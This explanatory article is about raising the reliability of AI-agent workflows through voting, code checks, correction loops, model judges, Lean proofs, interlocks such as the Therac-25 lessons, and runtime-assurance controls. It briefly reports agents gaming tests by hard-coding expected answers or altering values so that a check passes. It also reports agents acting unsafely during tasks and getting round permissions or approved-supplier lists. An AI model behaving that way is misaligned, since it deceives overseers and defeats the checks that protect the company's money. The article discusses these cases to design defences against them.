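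|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically 0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 36% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |

Going from 36% to 99% therefore takes only about one more answer per step. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even much longer tasks need only slightly more voting.

Voting works only if the pieces are small. If the model produced 1,000 moves at a time, two answers would agree only if all 1,000 moves matched. Under the same assumptions, voting on such blocks would cost more than 10,000 times as much as voting on single moves.

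The third part, which Meyerson and colleagues call red-flagging, discards suspicious answers before the vote. In their experiments, short answers were wrong roughly once in 1,000 times, but answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time. In one long answer, the model misread the position early on and then went back and forth until it hit the length limit. The system threw away any answer over 750 tokens and any in the wrong format. Repairing the format would have kept some bad answers, because a malformed answer was often a sign that the reasoning had gone wrong too. Constrained decoding would remove that warning sign, so it may be the wrong choice where it is easy to ask again.

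For the full run, the researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and fairly cheap model, with k = 3. It solved the 20-disk puzzle without a wrong move. More expensive reasoning models would have cost thousands of dollars more, even if they had made no errors.

### How far the result carries

A few lines of code solve the Towers of Hanoi perfectly, so by Sharma and Hegde's rule the whole job belongs in code. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and say they chose the puzzle to test execution. They gave the model the strategy and divided the task into steps themselves, whereas in most offices finding the right steps is a large part of the work. A program also could have rejected illegal moves and worked out each new position, which is where some of the errors arose. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), a theoretical study, similarly notes that MAKER relies on random repetition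 rather than on a check that can prove an answer wrong.

The researchers tried a version in which models split up multiplication problems themselves. With enough voting, it solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. These results are encouraging for letting models split up tasks, but a calculator is still the better tool for multiplication.

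The formula also assumes that every step is equally hard and that each answer is an independent attempt. In the full run, the first two answers were both wrong on noticeably more steps than the one or two that independence predicts, though discarding long and malformed answers reduced that number. In an early test with two runs over the same 10,000 random steps, the model never got the same step wrong twice.

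Step 10,241 needed 18 votes. The system lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and on this step the model repeatedly read one list backward. It treated disk 14 as the top disk, when the top disk was actually disk 2, and moved disk 13 onto that peg. The published examples of the two wrong answers contain this same illegal move but give different resulting positions. MAKER counts answers as matching only if both the move and the position agree, so it split the votes for this mistake between two candidates. If the positions had matched, the wrong move would have been harder to beat.

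A single such step can make the whole run fail. If the model gets one step right only 60% of the time, then voting with a required lead of k = 3 votes gets that step right 77% of the time, and the run can't succeed more often than that, however good the other steps are. If a wrong answer is more likely than the right one, voting lowers accuracy further. At 40% accuracy with one competing answer, a required lead of three gives the right result 23% of the time, and a lead of ten gives it less than 2% of the time.

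*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compared single answers from small models with votes among 64 answers, and voting lowered accuracy on most of the hard science problems. The study also looked for a way to predict, with little computation, which problems voting would hurt. Neither the agreement among a few sample answers nor the model's uncertainty about its own words worked. A large majority can mean that the model is right or that it is consistently wrong.

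Voting also needs answers that match. *DIANOIA* (2026) found that voting among five answers added only 2 percentage points on a set of programming problems, partly because correct programs can look quite different. In the invoice workflow, five readings of a total are easy to compare, but five drafts of an email to a supplier will rarely be the same.

### Whether different authors make different mistakes

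If one model repeats its own mistakes, the obvious remedy is to ask several models. Engineers long ago applied the same idea to human programmers in N-version programming, where separate teams write the same program from the same specification and the system takes the majority answer. The method gives its full benefit only if the versions fail independently.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests to be admitted to the experiment, and the researchers then ran all of them on a million random cases. Six never failed, and 23, including those six, were right more than 99.9% of the time.

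But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases. Their individual failure rates implied about 126 such cases if the failures had been independent. On two cases, eight of the 27 versions failed together. Four programmers had assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which isn't true when the computer rounds its numbers. Others overlooked one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. Programs from both universities shared these faults, so they didn't arise simply because the students had the same lecturer.

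Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and the two researchers defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had tested one small program, and they claimed only that the method may improve reliability less than the independence formula predicts, not that it never works.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They used the original specification, five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the admission test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with 115 expected. The most common mistake was again geometrical. To find the smallest circle around three points, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger than necessary.

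Voting still cut the average number of failed cases, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Ron and colleagues call this strong support for the method, but much of the gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures. The median program had no failures even without voting. Groups in which two programs shared the circle mistake still made it.

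A broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), found a less favorable result using solutions to 224 programming problems from twelve models. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, the share was 24%. Asking for unconventional solutions made almost no difference, so a company that wants variety has to use different models.

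The pattern is similar outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the figure was 87%. In that study, a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 answered correctly. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine models grading other models' answers were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Pairs from different model families were nearly as correlated as pairs from the same family.

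It isn't clear whether models share more or fewer errors as they improve. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models were more likely to share wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, while Nogueira and colleagues measured whether two programs failed the same tests. Both studies also used models well behind today's best, so a company would have to measure the overlap on its own work.

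Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, show how to turn such a measurement into a limit. In their model, each voter's judgment mixes a component that all the voters share with one of its own, and ρ is the share of the variation that is common. Adding voters averages out the private components but never the shared one. With single-voter accuracy p above one half, the error of a majority vote therefore can't fall below

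Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. To estimate ρ, they collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether to approve or reject items such as factual claims and computer programs. Between models of different families, ρ was about 0.6. If that value held for invoices, a crowd of models that are each 97% accurate would still be wrong about 0.8% of the time, however large the crowd. This would be a useful improvement on 3%, but it is well short of one in 100,000.

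For repeated answers from the same model, the median ρ was 1.00, and voting among three of them barely helped. MAKER succeeded by asking one model repeatedly, probably because its task produced a different kind of error. Moving a disk under an explicit rule is easy for the model, and most of its mistakes there are slips that a second attempt won't repeat. When the model judges whether a claim is true, its answer depends on what it learned in training, which is the same on every attempt. Reading an invoice involves both kinds of error, and the repeated runs from the model's initial test show which is more common.

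Some engineers have used a second version more cautiously, to detect disagreement. Knight and Leveson mention the wing flaps and slats of the Airbus A310, where two programs ran side by side and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much. A Swedish railway signaling system turned the lights red when its two programs disagreed. The invoice company could likewise have models from two developers read every total, and hold the payment if the totals differ. It would still pay the invoices that both models misread in the same way.

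## Checking the model's output with code

Checks are most useful when they compare the output with something that didn't come from a model, such as arithmetic, the company's own records or the result of running a program. If every model reads a smudged 3 on an invoice as an 8, comparing their answers won't reveal the mistake, but checking whether the line items add up to the total might.

How many errors a check catches depends on how much the code can know about the right answer. These are the main kinds, roughly from weakest to strongest:

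| Check | Errors it can detect | Errors it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Format | A missing field, or a date in the wrong form | A wrong value in the right form |
| Permitted range | A payment date in 2062, or a tax rate of 190% | A wrong value within the range |
| Match against a database | A supplier or order number that doesn't exist | The wrong supplier, if that supplier also exists, and mistakes in the database |
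| Recomputation | Amounts that don't add up | Wrong values that still add up, and values that aren't part of any calculation |
| Test suite | A program's wrong answer to a tested input | Wrong answers to inputs nobody tested |
| Formal proof checker | Any faulty step in a proof that a program meets its specification | A specification that doesn't match what people wanted |

Format and range checks take very little compute, but many misread values pass them because they look plausible. Narrowing the range catches more of these errors and raises more false alarms. For example, flagging every invoice for more than three times the supplier's usual amount will catch many misplaced decimal points but also stop genuine large orders.

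A database check catches more errors when it matches several fields together. If the model picks the wrong supplier, the name may still be in the company's records. But that supplier probably won't have an open order with the same number and amount.

Some values contain check digits that code can use to detect errors. An IBAN has two, which the bank calculates from the rest of the number. To test an IBAN, code moves its first four characters to the end, turns each letter into a two-digit number and divides the result by 97. A valid IBAN leaves a remainder of 1. Misreading one digit as another always changes the remainder, and only about one in 97 random wrong numbers passes.

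A fraudster's IBAN passes this test too, because it belongs to a real account. Only the comparison with the supplier's record can expose it. If the IBAN on the page differs from the record and its check digits are wrong, someone has probably misread or mistyped it, and code can have the model read it again. If the check digits are right, the supplier may have changed banks or someone may be attempting fraud, and a person should telephone the supplier.

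### Testing a program

When the model's output is a program, other code can test it by running it. *Agentic Code Quality* (2026), an essay on software written by agents, recommends several kinds of check. Unit tests run small parts of the program on chosen inputs. Property tests try many inputs to find one that breaks a general rule, such as "the payment date is never before the invoice date". Acceptance tests check whether the program does what its users asked for.

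Mutation testing measures how good the tests are. A tool makes small changes to the program, such as replacing a plus with a minus, and runs the tests again after each one. If the tests fail for 60 of 100 changes, they have caught 60% of the planted mistakes. That figure is a rough estimate of the share of the model's own mistakes they would catch. It is probably too high, because a model that has misunderstood the task makes subtler mistakes than a swapped sign. *Agentic Code Quality* sensibly argues that how demanding the checks are matters more than how many there are.

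A program can pass a test suite and still have many errors. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, one program passed the admission test and then failed on about 1% of the random cases. Agents also sometimes pass a test without doing the task, for instance by writing code that returns the expected answers for the tested inputs. It helps to keep some tests where the agent can't read them.

### Correcting what the check finds

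A failed check can simply stop the invoice, or it can start another attempt. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, describes a loop for doing the latter:

1. **Execute.** The model does the step.
2. **Observe.** The system reads the result back by a different path from the one that produced it.
3. **Compare.** The system compares what it has read with the original instructions.
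4. **Correct.** If they disagree, the model makes a specific fix and the system observes the result again. If they agree, the system accepts the result.

The separate path matters because some errors don't appear in the model's own record of its work. For example, a model that writes a formula into a spreadsheet file has the formula's text but not the number the spreadsheet will display.

Four rates determine how much the loop helps. The catch rate c is the probability that the check flags an error, and the fix rate r is the probability that the loop then repairs it. The false-alarm rate f is the probability that the check flags a correct result, and the breakage rate b is the probability that the loop then makes that result wrong.

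A step can come out right because it was right originally and survived the check, which has probability p(1 − fb). It can also come out right because it was wrong and the loop caught and repaired it, which has probability (1 − p)cr. The success rate after the loop is therefore

p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr.

Suppose a model gets a step right 97% of the time. The check catches 60% of errors, and the model repairs 90% of those. The check also flags 1% of correct results, and one in ten of these false alarms ruins the result. Then

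p′ = 0.97 × (1 − 0.01 × 0.1) + 0.03 × 0.6 × 0.9 ≈ 0.985.

The loop has cut the error rate from 3% to about 1.5%. If all ten steps of a task improve this much and their errors are independent, the task's success rate rises from 74% to 86%.

The check missed most of the remaining errors. These account for 1.2 of the 1.5 percentage points, failed repairs for about 0.2, and broken results for 0.1. Better repairs would therefore make little difference, but raising the catch rate to 90% would cut the error rate to about 0.7%.

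The loop does harm when it ruins more results than it repairs, or when pfb is greater than (1 − p)cr. This becomes more likely as models improve, because there are fewer errors to repair and more correct results to ruin. With the rates above, the loop breaks even when the model is right about 99.8% of the time. If a new model gets the step right 99.9% of the time, the same loop lowers this to about 99.85%. A company that changes models should therefore measure the loop's effect again. It may do better to keep the check but stop automatic corrections, so that a flag only holds the case for a person to review.

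If the code returns an error because the net amount and tax don't add up to the total, the model can make the check pass by changing the wrong number. Counting how often the check passes on the second attempt would then overstate the fix rate, so someone has to compare the repaired values with the original invoices.

### The loop in a commercial product

Dastidar measured most of these rates in Leni, an AI business analyst. Dastidar founded and runs the company that sells Leni, so this is a vendor's test of its own system, but Dastidar is unusually candid about the results. For example, the study corrects a score from an earlier company report that had mixed results from single attempts with the best results from several attempts.

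The main test was SpreadsheetBench Verified, a set of 400 spreadsheet tasks in which every cell of the answer must be right. Claude Opus 4.6 edits the spreadsheet with a library that writes formulas but doesn't calculate them. LibreOffice, an ordinary spreadsheet program, then calculates the formulas, and separate code reads the results. A small model trained for the purpose, rather than ordinary code, compares those results with the task and flags anything that looks wrong.

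Opus 4.6 alone completed 80.25% of the tasks and the full system completed 91.25%, a gain of 11.0 percentage points. Scaffolding and prompting accounted for 9.5 of these points. The recalculation loop added only 1.5 points, or six tasks.

The loop ran on 397 tasks, and 40 of the results contained an error when the small model compared them. The small model flagged eight of these, and Opus repaired six.

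| | Correct result | Wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| Small model accepted it | 357 | 32 |
| Small model flagged it | 0 | 8 (6 repaired) |

The catch rate was therefore 8/40, or 0.20, and the fix rate 6/8, or 0.75, with no false alarms. Dastidar notes that the measured gain matches the formula, but the match is guaranteed because all three rates come from the same run. Multiplying 40/397 by 8/40 and 6/8 gives the measured gain of 6/397 however the loop behaves. A proper test would use rates from one set of tasks to predict the gain on another.

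The sample is also small. With 40 errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 35%. In the study, 26 tasks went through a second round after the agent changed its output. That is more than three times the number of flags, so the table may not record every change the loop caused.

The split between scaffolding and loop is also uncertain, because the 80.25% comes from a public leaderboard entry that used a three-line prompt, and Dastidar didn't rerun it. Some of the 9.5 points may come from other differences between the two setups. Still, the loop's share would have to be several times larger to change the practical lesson of improving the basic workflow before building an elaborate system of corrections.

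The study hasn't yet classified the 32 missed errors. Some may be misunderstandings of the task, which recalculation can't catch because it shows what number a formula produces, not whether the user wanted that formula. Dastidar estimates that a better comparison could add up to eight points, assuming the model would repair every error the comparison caught. At the measured fix rate, catching all 32 would add about six points.

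The loop rescued six tasks when the small model checked Opus's spreadsheets, but two when Opus checked its own. Dastidar suggests that a model tends to rationalize what it has just written. This is plausible, but a difference of four tasks between single runs is weak evidence. The small model was also trained for this job, and the study didn't test a large model from another company, which would have helped separate the effects of independence and training.

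### When another model does the checking

Many outputs can't be checked by recomputing them. Code can't calculate, for example, whether an email answers a supplier's question or whether an agent has booked the right restaurant. Companies often use another model to judge such work, and these judges vary widely in quality.

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the Universal Verifier, which judges whether an agent has completed a task on the web. The verifier first writes a list of criteria from the task alone. It then scores every screenshot from the agent's run for relevance to each criterion, examines the most relevant ones and decides whether the user got what they wanted. A separate pass checks for unrequested side effects, such as an extra item in a shopping cart.

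It is important to write the criteria before looking at the run, because a model that wrote them and scored the run against them in a single call tailored them to whatever the agent had done. Models also invented requirements that weren't in the task, which leads to false alarms. The researchers estimate that about half of the verifier's improvement in agreement with people came from better criteria.

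They compared the verifier with two older judges on 140 runs labeled by their own experts and 106 labeled by outside annotators. (They call a failed run that the judge accepts a "false positive", so the catch rates below are 100% minus their false-positive rates.)

| Judge | Catch rate, 140 runs | False-alarm rate, 140 runs | Catch rate, 106 runs | False-alarm rate, 106 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
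| WebVoyager with GPT-4o | 55% | 24% | 40% | 12% |
| WebVoyager with GPT-5.2 | 90% | 44% | 72% | 18% |
| WebJudge with o4-mini | 78% | 33% | 60% | 12% |
| WebJudge with GPT-5.2 | 93% | 57% | 74% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier with GPT-5.2 | 99% | 32% | 92% | 31% |

Giving the older judges a newer model made them catch more failures but also reject more good work. In the set of 140, the Universal Verifier caught more failures than the upgraded judges and rejected less good work. In the other set, it caught the most failures but also rejected the most good work, so some of its advantage there may come from being stricter.

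Its false alarms would be a serious problem in a correction loop. In the earlier example, the step had 97% accuracy, with a fix rate of 90% and a breakage rate of 10%. Using a check with a 99% catch rate and a 32% false-alarm rate there would lower the success rate slightly, to 96.6%.

The same verifier could be very useful if it held the flagged cases for a person to review. It would miss only about three errors in 10,000 cases. But the person would receive about a third of all cases, and more than nine in ten of those would be correct.

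These rates may not apply to a company's own work. The published figures imply that only about 60 of the 140 runs were failures, so the 99% is based on very few errors. All the runs also came from Fara-7B, a small model whose mistakes may be easier to spot than a stronger model's.

The labels are uncertain. The verifier agreed with the outside annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. After reading the verifier's reasoning, the annotators changed about 17% of their judgments, nearly always from success to failure. So some of the apparent false alarms were probably real failures that people had missed, although people can also be too quick to accept a machine's explanation.

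A model-based check doesn't always raise so many false alarms. Dastidar tested one on 100 questions that rested on invented facts or methods. Before the system answered, a small model broke each question into claims and decided whether each was genuine. With Opus 4.6 as the main model, the system correctly rejected 97% of the questions, compared with 87% for Opus alone. In a separate test, the system answered all 100 genuine expert questions, which puts its false-alarm rate on such questions below about 4%. However, those genuine questions weren't designed to look suspicious, and models scored the responses in the first test.

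### Proof checkers

A formal proof checker comes closest to catching every error. The best known is Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains Lean's appeal to mathematicians, who can't personally verify every result they rely on. They rewrite a proof as code, and Lean checks that each step follows from the rules of logic and what came before.

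Lean can check a proof in this form mechanically, even though finding one can be extremely hard, so it doesn't matter whether a careful mathematician or an unreliable model wrote it. If the proof has a gap, Lean rejects it and the model can try again. In the formula, the catch rate is practically 1 and the false-alarm rate is 0, so repeated attempts can't make things worse.

The remaining doubt about the checking itself is whether Lean's kernel, the core program that accepts or rejects each proof, has a bug that could let a false proof through. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, mentions that the software has had such a bug. In his talk *Lean*, de Moura (2026), who created the software, points out that the kernel is small and that other programs can check the same proofs independently. A false proof is much less likely to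 get past two different checkers than one.

OpenAI's October 2026 mathematics release shows both the strength of this kind of check and how easily people can overstate it. The company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 problems, then withdrew three the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two depended on that manuscript's construction.

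About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, and Xena confirms that none of the three withdrawn ones did. OpenAI had warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues," as quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of some of the results.

The withdrawals alone are weak evidence for proof checking. All three go back to a single error, and because 55% of the manuscripts had no Lean code, that error was more likely than not to fall among them by chance. The better reason for confidence is that Lean won't compile a proof that depends on a wrong sign. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that another 14 papers needed repairs, which they consider normal for mathematics at this level.

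The same method works for software, because one can also prove statements such as "this program never reads outside its memory." De Moura describes how a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean. The new version passed the existing tests, and the AI then proved it correct for every possible input.

Cost used to rule out such proofs for most software. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took experts 20 person-years.

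### The specification gap

A proof establishes only the statement that someone wrote down. Suppose a programmer proves that a program for reading invoice files can't crash with a memory error on any file up to a certain size. This is valuable, but it doesn't cover larger files or show that the program reads the amounts correctly.

Even a natural specification can be too weak. One obvious requirement for a compression program is that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original, but a program that leaves every file unchanged also meets this requirement.

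Xena gives an example of the opposite error, a statement that is too strong to be true. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A short Lean version looks right, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This makes the statement false, so people would notice the mistake when they couldn't prove it. Statements that are too easy to prove are more dangerous, because the proof succeeds and nothing seems wrong.

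In OpenAI's release, some of the Lean code proved less than a reader might assume. Of the 290 results with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 whose code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main results, but people who hear that a paper "was checked in Lean" may assume that it did.

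How hard a specification is to check depends mostly on its length. Leech and colleagues note that the statement of a major result about the Riemann zeta function takes nine lines and uses a definition from Lean's standard mathematics library. An expert can read that in a few minutes. The statement in the company Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups is much harder to check. By Xena's count, it depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

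Someone also has to run the checker. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had 13 million lines of code, and Xena's author ran out of memory trying to compile it. The code compiled after Anthropic provided a machine with 500 gigabytes of memory.

A model's written explanation can also differ from the version that the computer checks. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but the argument factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked the model to write this argument in Lean, and it returned a valid proof with the correct factors. A user who saw only that the code compiled might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

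Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. At one point the written paper gives a bound that requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem requires five. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong, only that Lean hasn't checked it. A business has the same problem when a model supplies both a tested calculation and a written account of how it works. The tests cover only the calculation, so somebody still has to read the account.

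Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result concerns the worst case and matters less for short statements. According to Xena, an expert can usually tell whether a Lean statement matches the theorem in the paper.

Even with a proof that no invoice number ever triggers two payments, the software can pay the same invoice twice. If a supplier resends an invoice and the model misreads a zero in its number as the letter O, the software has two different numbers and pays both, though the proof is still valid. The company would need a further check, such as looking for payments to the same supplier with the same amount and date. That would catch this error but would also flag two genuine bills for the same amount sent on one day.

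A good way to look for such gaps is to ask what useless or harmful system would still meet the specification. A system that never paid anyone would satisfy the rule against double payments, so the company also needs a rule about paying valid invoices on time. This question is much easier to ask about a short rule than a long one. The finance director can read and criticize the rule "Money goes only to accounts on the approved list" without knowing anything about Lean.

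## Interlocks that block harmful actions

The payment service can enforce the finance director's rule just by looking up the account on the approved list. It doesn't need to determine whether the invoice is genuine or whether the model read it correctly. Unlike a check, which looks for evidence of errors, an interlock limits what can happen whether or not the work is correct.

An interlock doesn't raise the success rate. If the model picks a stranger's account and the service blocks the payment, the company keeps its money, but the supplier still hasn't been paid. An interlock can even lower the rate by blocking correct payments. If the model handles 97% of invoices correctly and the service wrongly blocks one correct payment in 200, only about 96.5% of invoices are paid correctly.

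The interlock gives the company a limit on harm that it can test. Testing the payment service is much quicker than running the model on 300,000 invoices, because nobody has to wait for the model to make a rare mistake. Testers can send the service 3,000 forbidden requests in an afternoon, and if it rejects them all, it probably lets through fewer than one in 1,000. If the model attempts a payment to an unlisted account once in 1,000 invoices, and the two kinds of failure are unrelated, fewer than one invoice in a million results in such a payment. The service's test result still holds when the company changes models.

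Checking whether an agent finished its task is no substitute for an interlock. Jarmak cites a benchmark in which Zhou and colleagues planted hazards in 328 office-style tasks and ran agents on them 6,560 times. The agents did something unsafe in 68% of runs, and in nearly all of those they also completed the task.

### The Therac-25 accidents

Between June 1985 and January 1987, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six patients. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed what happened from lawsuits and regulators' records. (Leveson also ran the 1986 experiment on independently written programs.)

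The machine could treat a tumor with electrons or X-rays. X-ray mode used an electron beam about 100 times stronger than electron mode did. The beam struck a target to produce X-rays, and a filter absorbed much of the output and evened out the rest. A turntable moved the right parts into the beam for each mode. If the strong beam came on with the wrong parts in place, the patient could receive a lethal dose.

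The previous model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the beam. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), the manufacturer, didn't duplicate all of this hardware in the Therac-25 and relied more on software. In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL left out programming errors and put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, without explaining the number.

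| Date | Hospital | What happened | AECL's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | The patient received perhaps 15,000 to 20,000 rads (a typical treatment is about 200) | Told the hospital this couldn't happen |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | The machine stopped and showed "no dose", and the operator restarted it four times | Blamed a switch, but couldn't reproduce the fault |
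| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | The patient developed a striped burn | Ruled out an overdose |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | The patient received perhaps 16,500 to 25,000 rads and died five months later | Found no fault and suggested an electrical problem |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | A second patient died within three weeks | Reproduced the fault once the hospital's physicist had explained how |
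| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | The patient received perhaps 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86 and died in April | Found a different software fault |

In both Tyler accidents, the operator typed "x" for X-ray by habit, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and during most of that time one part of the software ignored edits, so the beam kept its X-ray settings. But another part registered the change and moved the turntable to the electron position.

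The machine then stopped and displayed the message "Malfunction 54", which the manual didn't explain, and a dose reading that was far too low. In March the operator, who was used to harmless stops, pressed the key to proceed and gave the patient a second dose.

The last accident involved an interlock that existed only in software. The program was supposed to check the turntable before turning on the beam, but it skipped this check whenever a certain counter was zero. A setup routine added one to the counter on every pass, and because the counter couldn't go above 255, it returned to zero on every 256th pass. At Yakima, the operator happened to press the "set" button at that moment, and the beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position.

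The Therac-20 had the same bug that killed two people in Tyler, Texas, but its protective circuits kept the beam off each time the bug occurred at the University of Chicago. Frank Borger, a physicist there, had noticed that fuses and breakers on the center's Therac-20 tripped, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class of students started using it. After hearing about the Tyler accidents, he found that the students' unusual ways of editing the settings were triggering the bug.

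Those circuits had also hidden the bug for years, because nobody had asked why the fuses kept blowing. A company should log every action its interlocks block and have someone look for patterns. If the agent keeps trying to pay unlisted accounts, something earlier in the process needs fixing.

Leveson points out in *Medical Devices* that the Therac-25 software was highly reliable. It worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and the manufacturer, AECL, took this as evidence of safety.

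### What independence requires

After the Hamilton accident, a consultant recommended a separate sensor for the turntable's position, and the Canadian regulator asked AECL for one in November 1985. AECL didn't comply at the time, and four more patients received overdoses. In February 1987 the US Food and Drug Administration concluded that software alone could not ensure safe operation and demanded a hardware interlock. AECL then added the position sensor, an interlock circuit for the turntable and another circuit that cut the beam after a single pulse above a fixed limit.

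Where possible, an interlock should measure the harmful thing directly. The position sensor might not have prevented the deaths at Tyler, because the turntable was in the position the operator's final entry called for and the fault was in the beam's strength. The pulse circuit covers both kinds of accident because it measures the radiation itself.

An interlock also needs its own source of information. The beam at Tyler was too strong for the dose sensors to measure correctly, so they gave a low reading and the operator couldn't see the overdose. In the invoice workflow, the payment service should read the account number from the instruction it is about to send to the bank, not from the agent's description of the payment.

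An interlock must be able to stop an action without relying on the system it guards. For example, if only the payment service has the bank credentials, an agent can't pay anyone without going through it. The agent must also be unable to change the interlock's rules. A list of approved suppliers gives little protection if the agent can add a supplier to it, either directly or through another program with broader permissions.

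An interlock doesn't have to be hardware, because a small separate program can be independent enough. Even a mechanical device may not be independent enough if it waits for a signal from the main computer. Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25*, a 2017 retrospective, that the hardware backups still in use are often controlled by software.

### A trusted controller in reserve

A radiation machine can switch off its beam, but an aircraft can't stop in flight. For systems that can't safely shut down, engineers use runtime assurance. The best-known version is the Simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It pairs a capable controller that nobody has shown to be safe, such as a neural network, with a simpler one that engineers have analyzed thoroughly. A monitor lets the capable controller run until the system gets close to a safety boundary, then switches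 to the simpler one.

The monitor has to act while the system is still in a recoverable state, meaning one from which the simple controller can keep it safe. Engineers work out these states in advance. At each step, the monitor checks whether any action by the capable controller could take the system out of the recoverable states before the next step. If so, it immediately switches to the simple controller. Because the system starts in a recoverable state and the monitor keeps it in one, the capable controller can't cause an accident, whatever it does. This holds only if the monitor, simple controller and sensors work correctly and the engineers' model of how the system moves is accurate.

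A driverless car heading for a wall at 20 meters per second needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 meters to stop if it can brake at 5 m/s². If the monitor checks every tenth of a second and the car can accelerate at 3 m/s², the car could travel about two more meters between checks and reach 20.3 meters per second. It would then need about 41 meters to stop, so the monitor has to brake when the car is about 43 meters from the wall.

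F-16 fighters in the US Air Force have used a system of this kind since 2014, with the human pilot as the untrusted controller. Automatic ground-collision avoidance continually calculates the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system flies the maneuver and then returns control to the pilot. In 2016 it rescued a student pilot who had passed out in a hard turn, and it has saved more than ten pilots in all.

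Its designers ranked avoiding the ground third, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and they would soon switch off a system that kept interrupting them.

The same idea makes it easier to try out AI pilots. In 2023, AI systems flew a modified F-16, the X-62A, in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could take over, but didn't have to during the dogfights. This result is encouraging, but there were far too few flights to show that the failure rate is low, so the case for safety still depends on having safety pilots aboard.

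In the invoice workflow, the simple controller can be a rule that holds the payment and puts it in a person's queue. The boundary is the moment the money leaves the company.

### Limits for software agents

Several ordinary controls keep an agent on the right side of that boundary:

| Control | Invoice example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | The agent can read supplier records but not change them | The agent finds another credential that can |
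| Staged writes | Payments wait until 5 p.m. before going to the bank | Nobody looks at them before then |
| Dry run | The agent lists the records it would delete, and code rejects a list of more than ten | The agent later runs a different command |
| Spending cap | The service pays newly approved accounts at most $100,000 a day in total | Two agents use the same remaining allowance at once |
| Separate backups | A different account holds copies that the agent's credentials can't delete | The copies turn out not to work |

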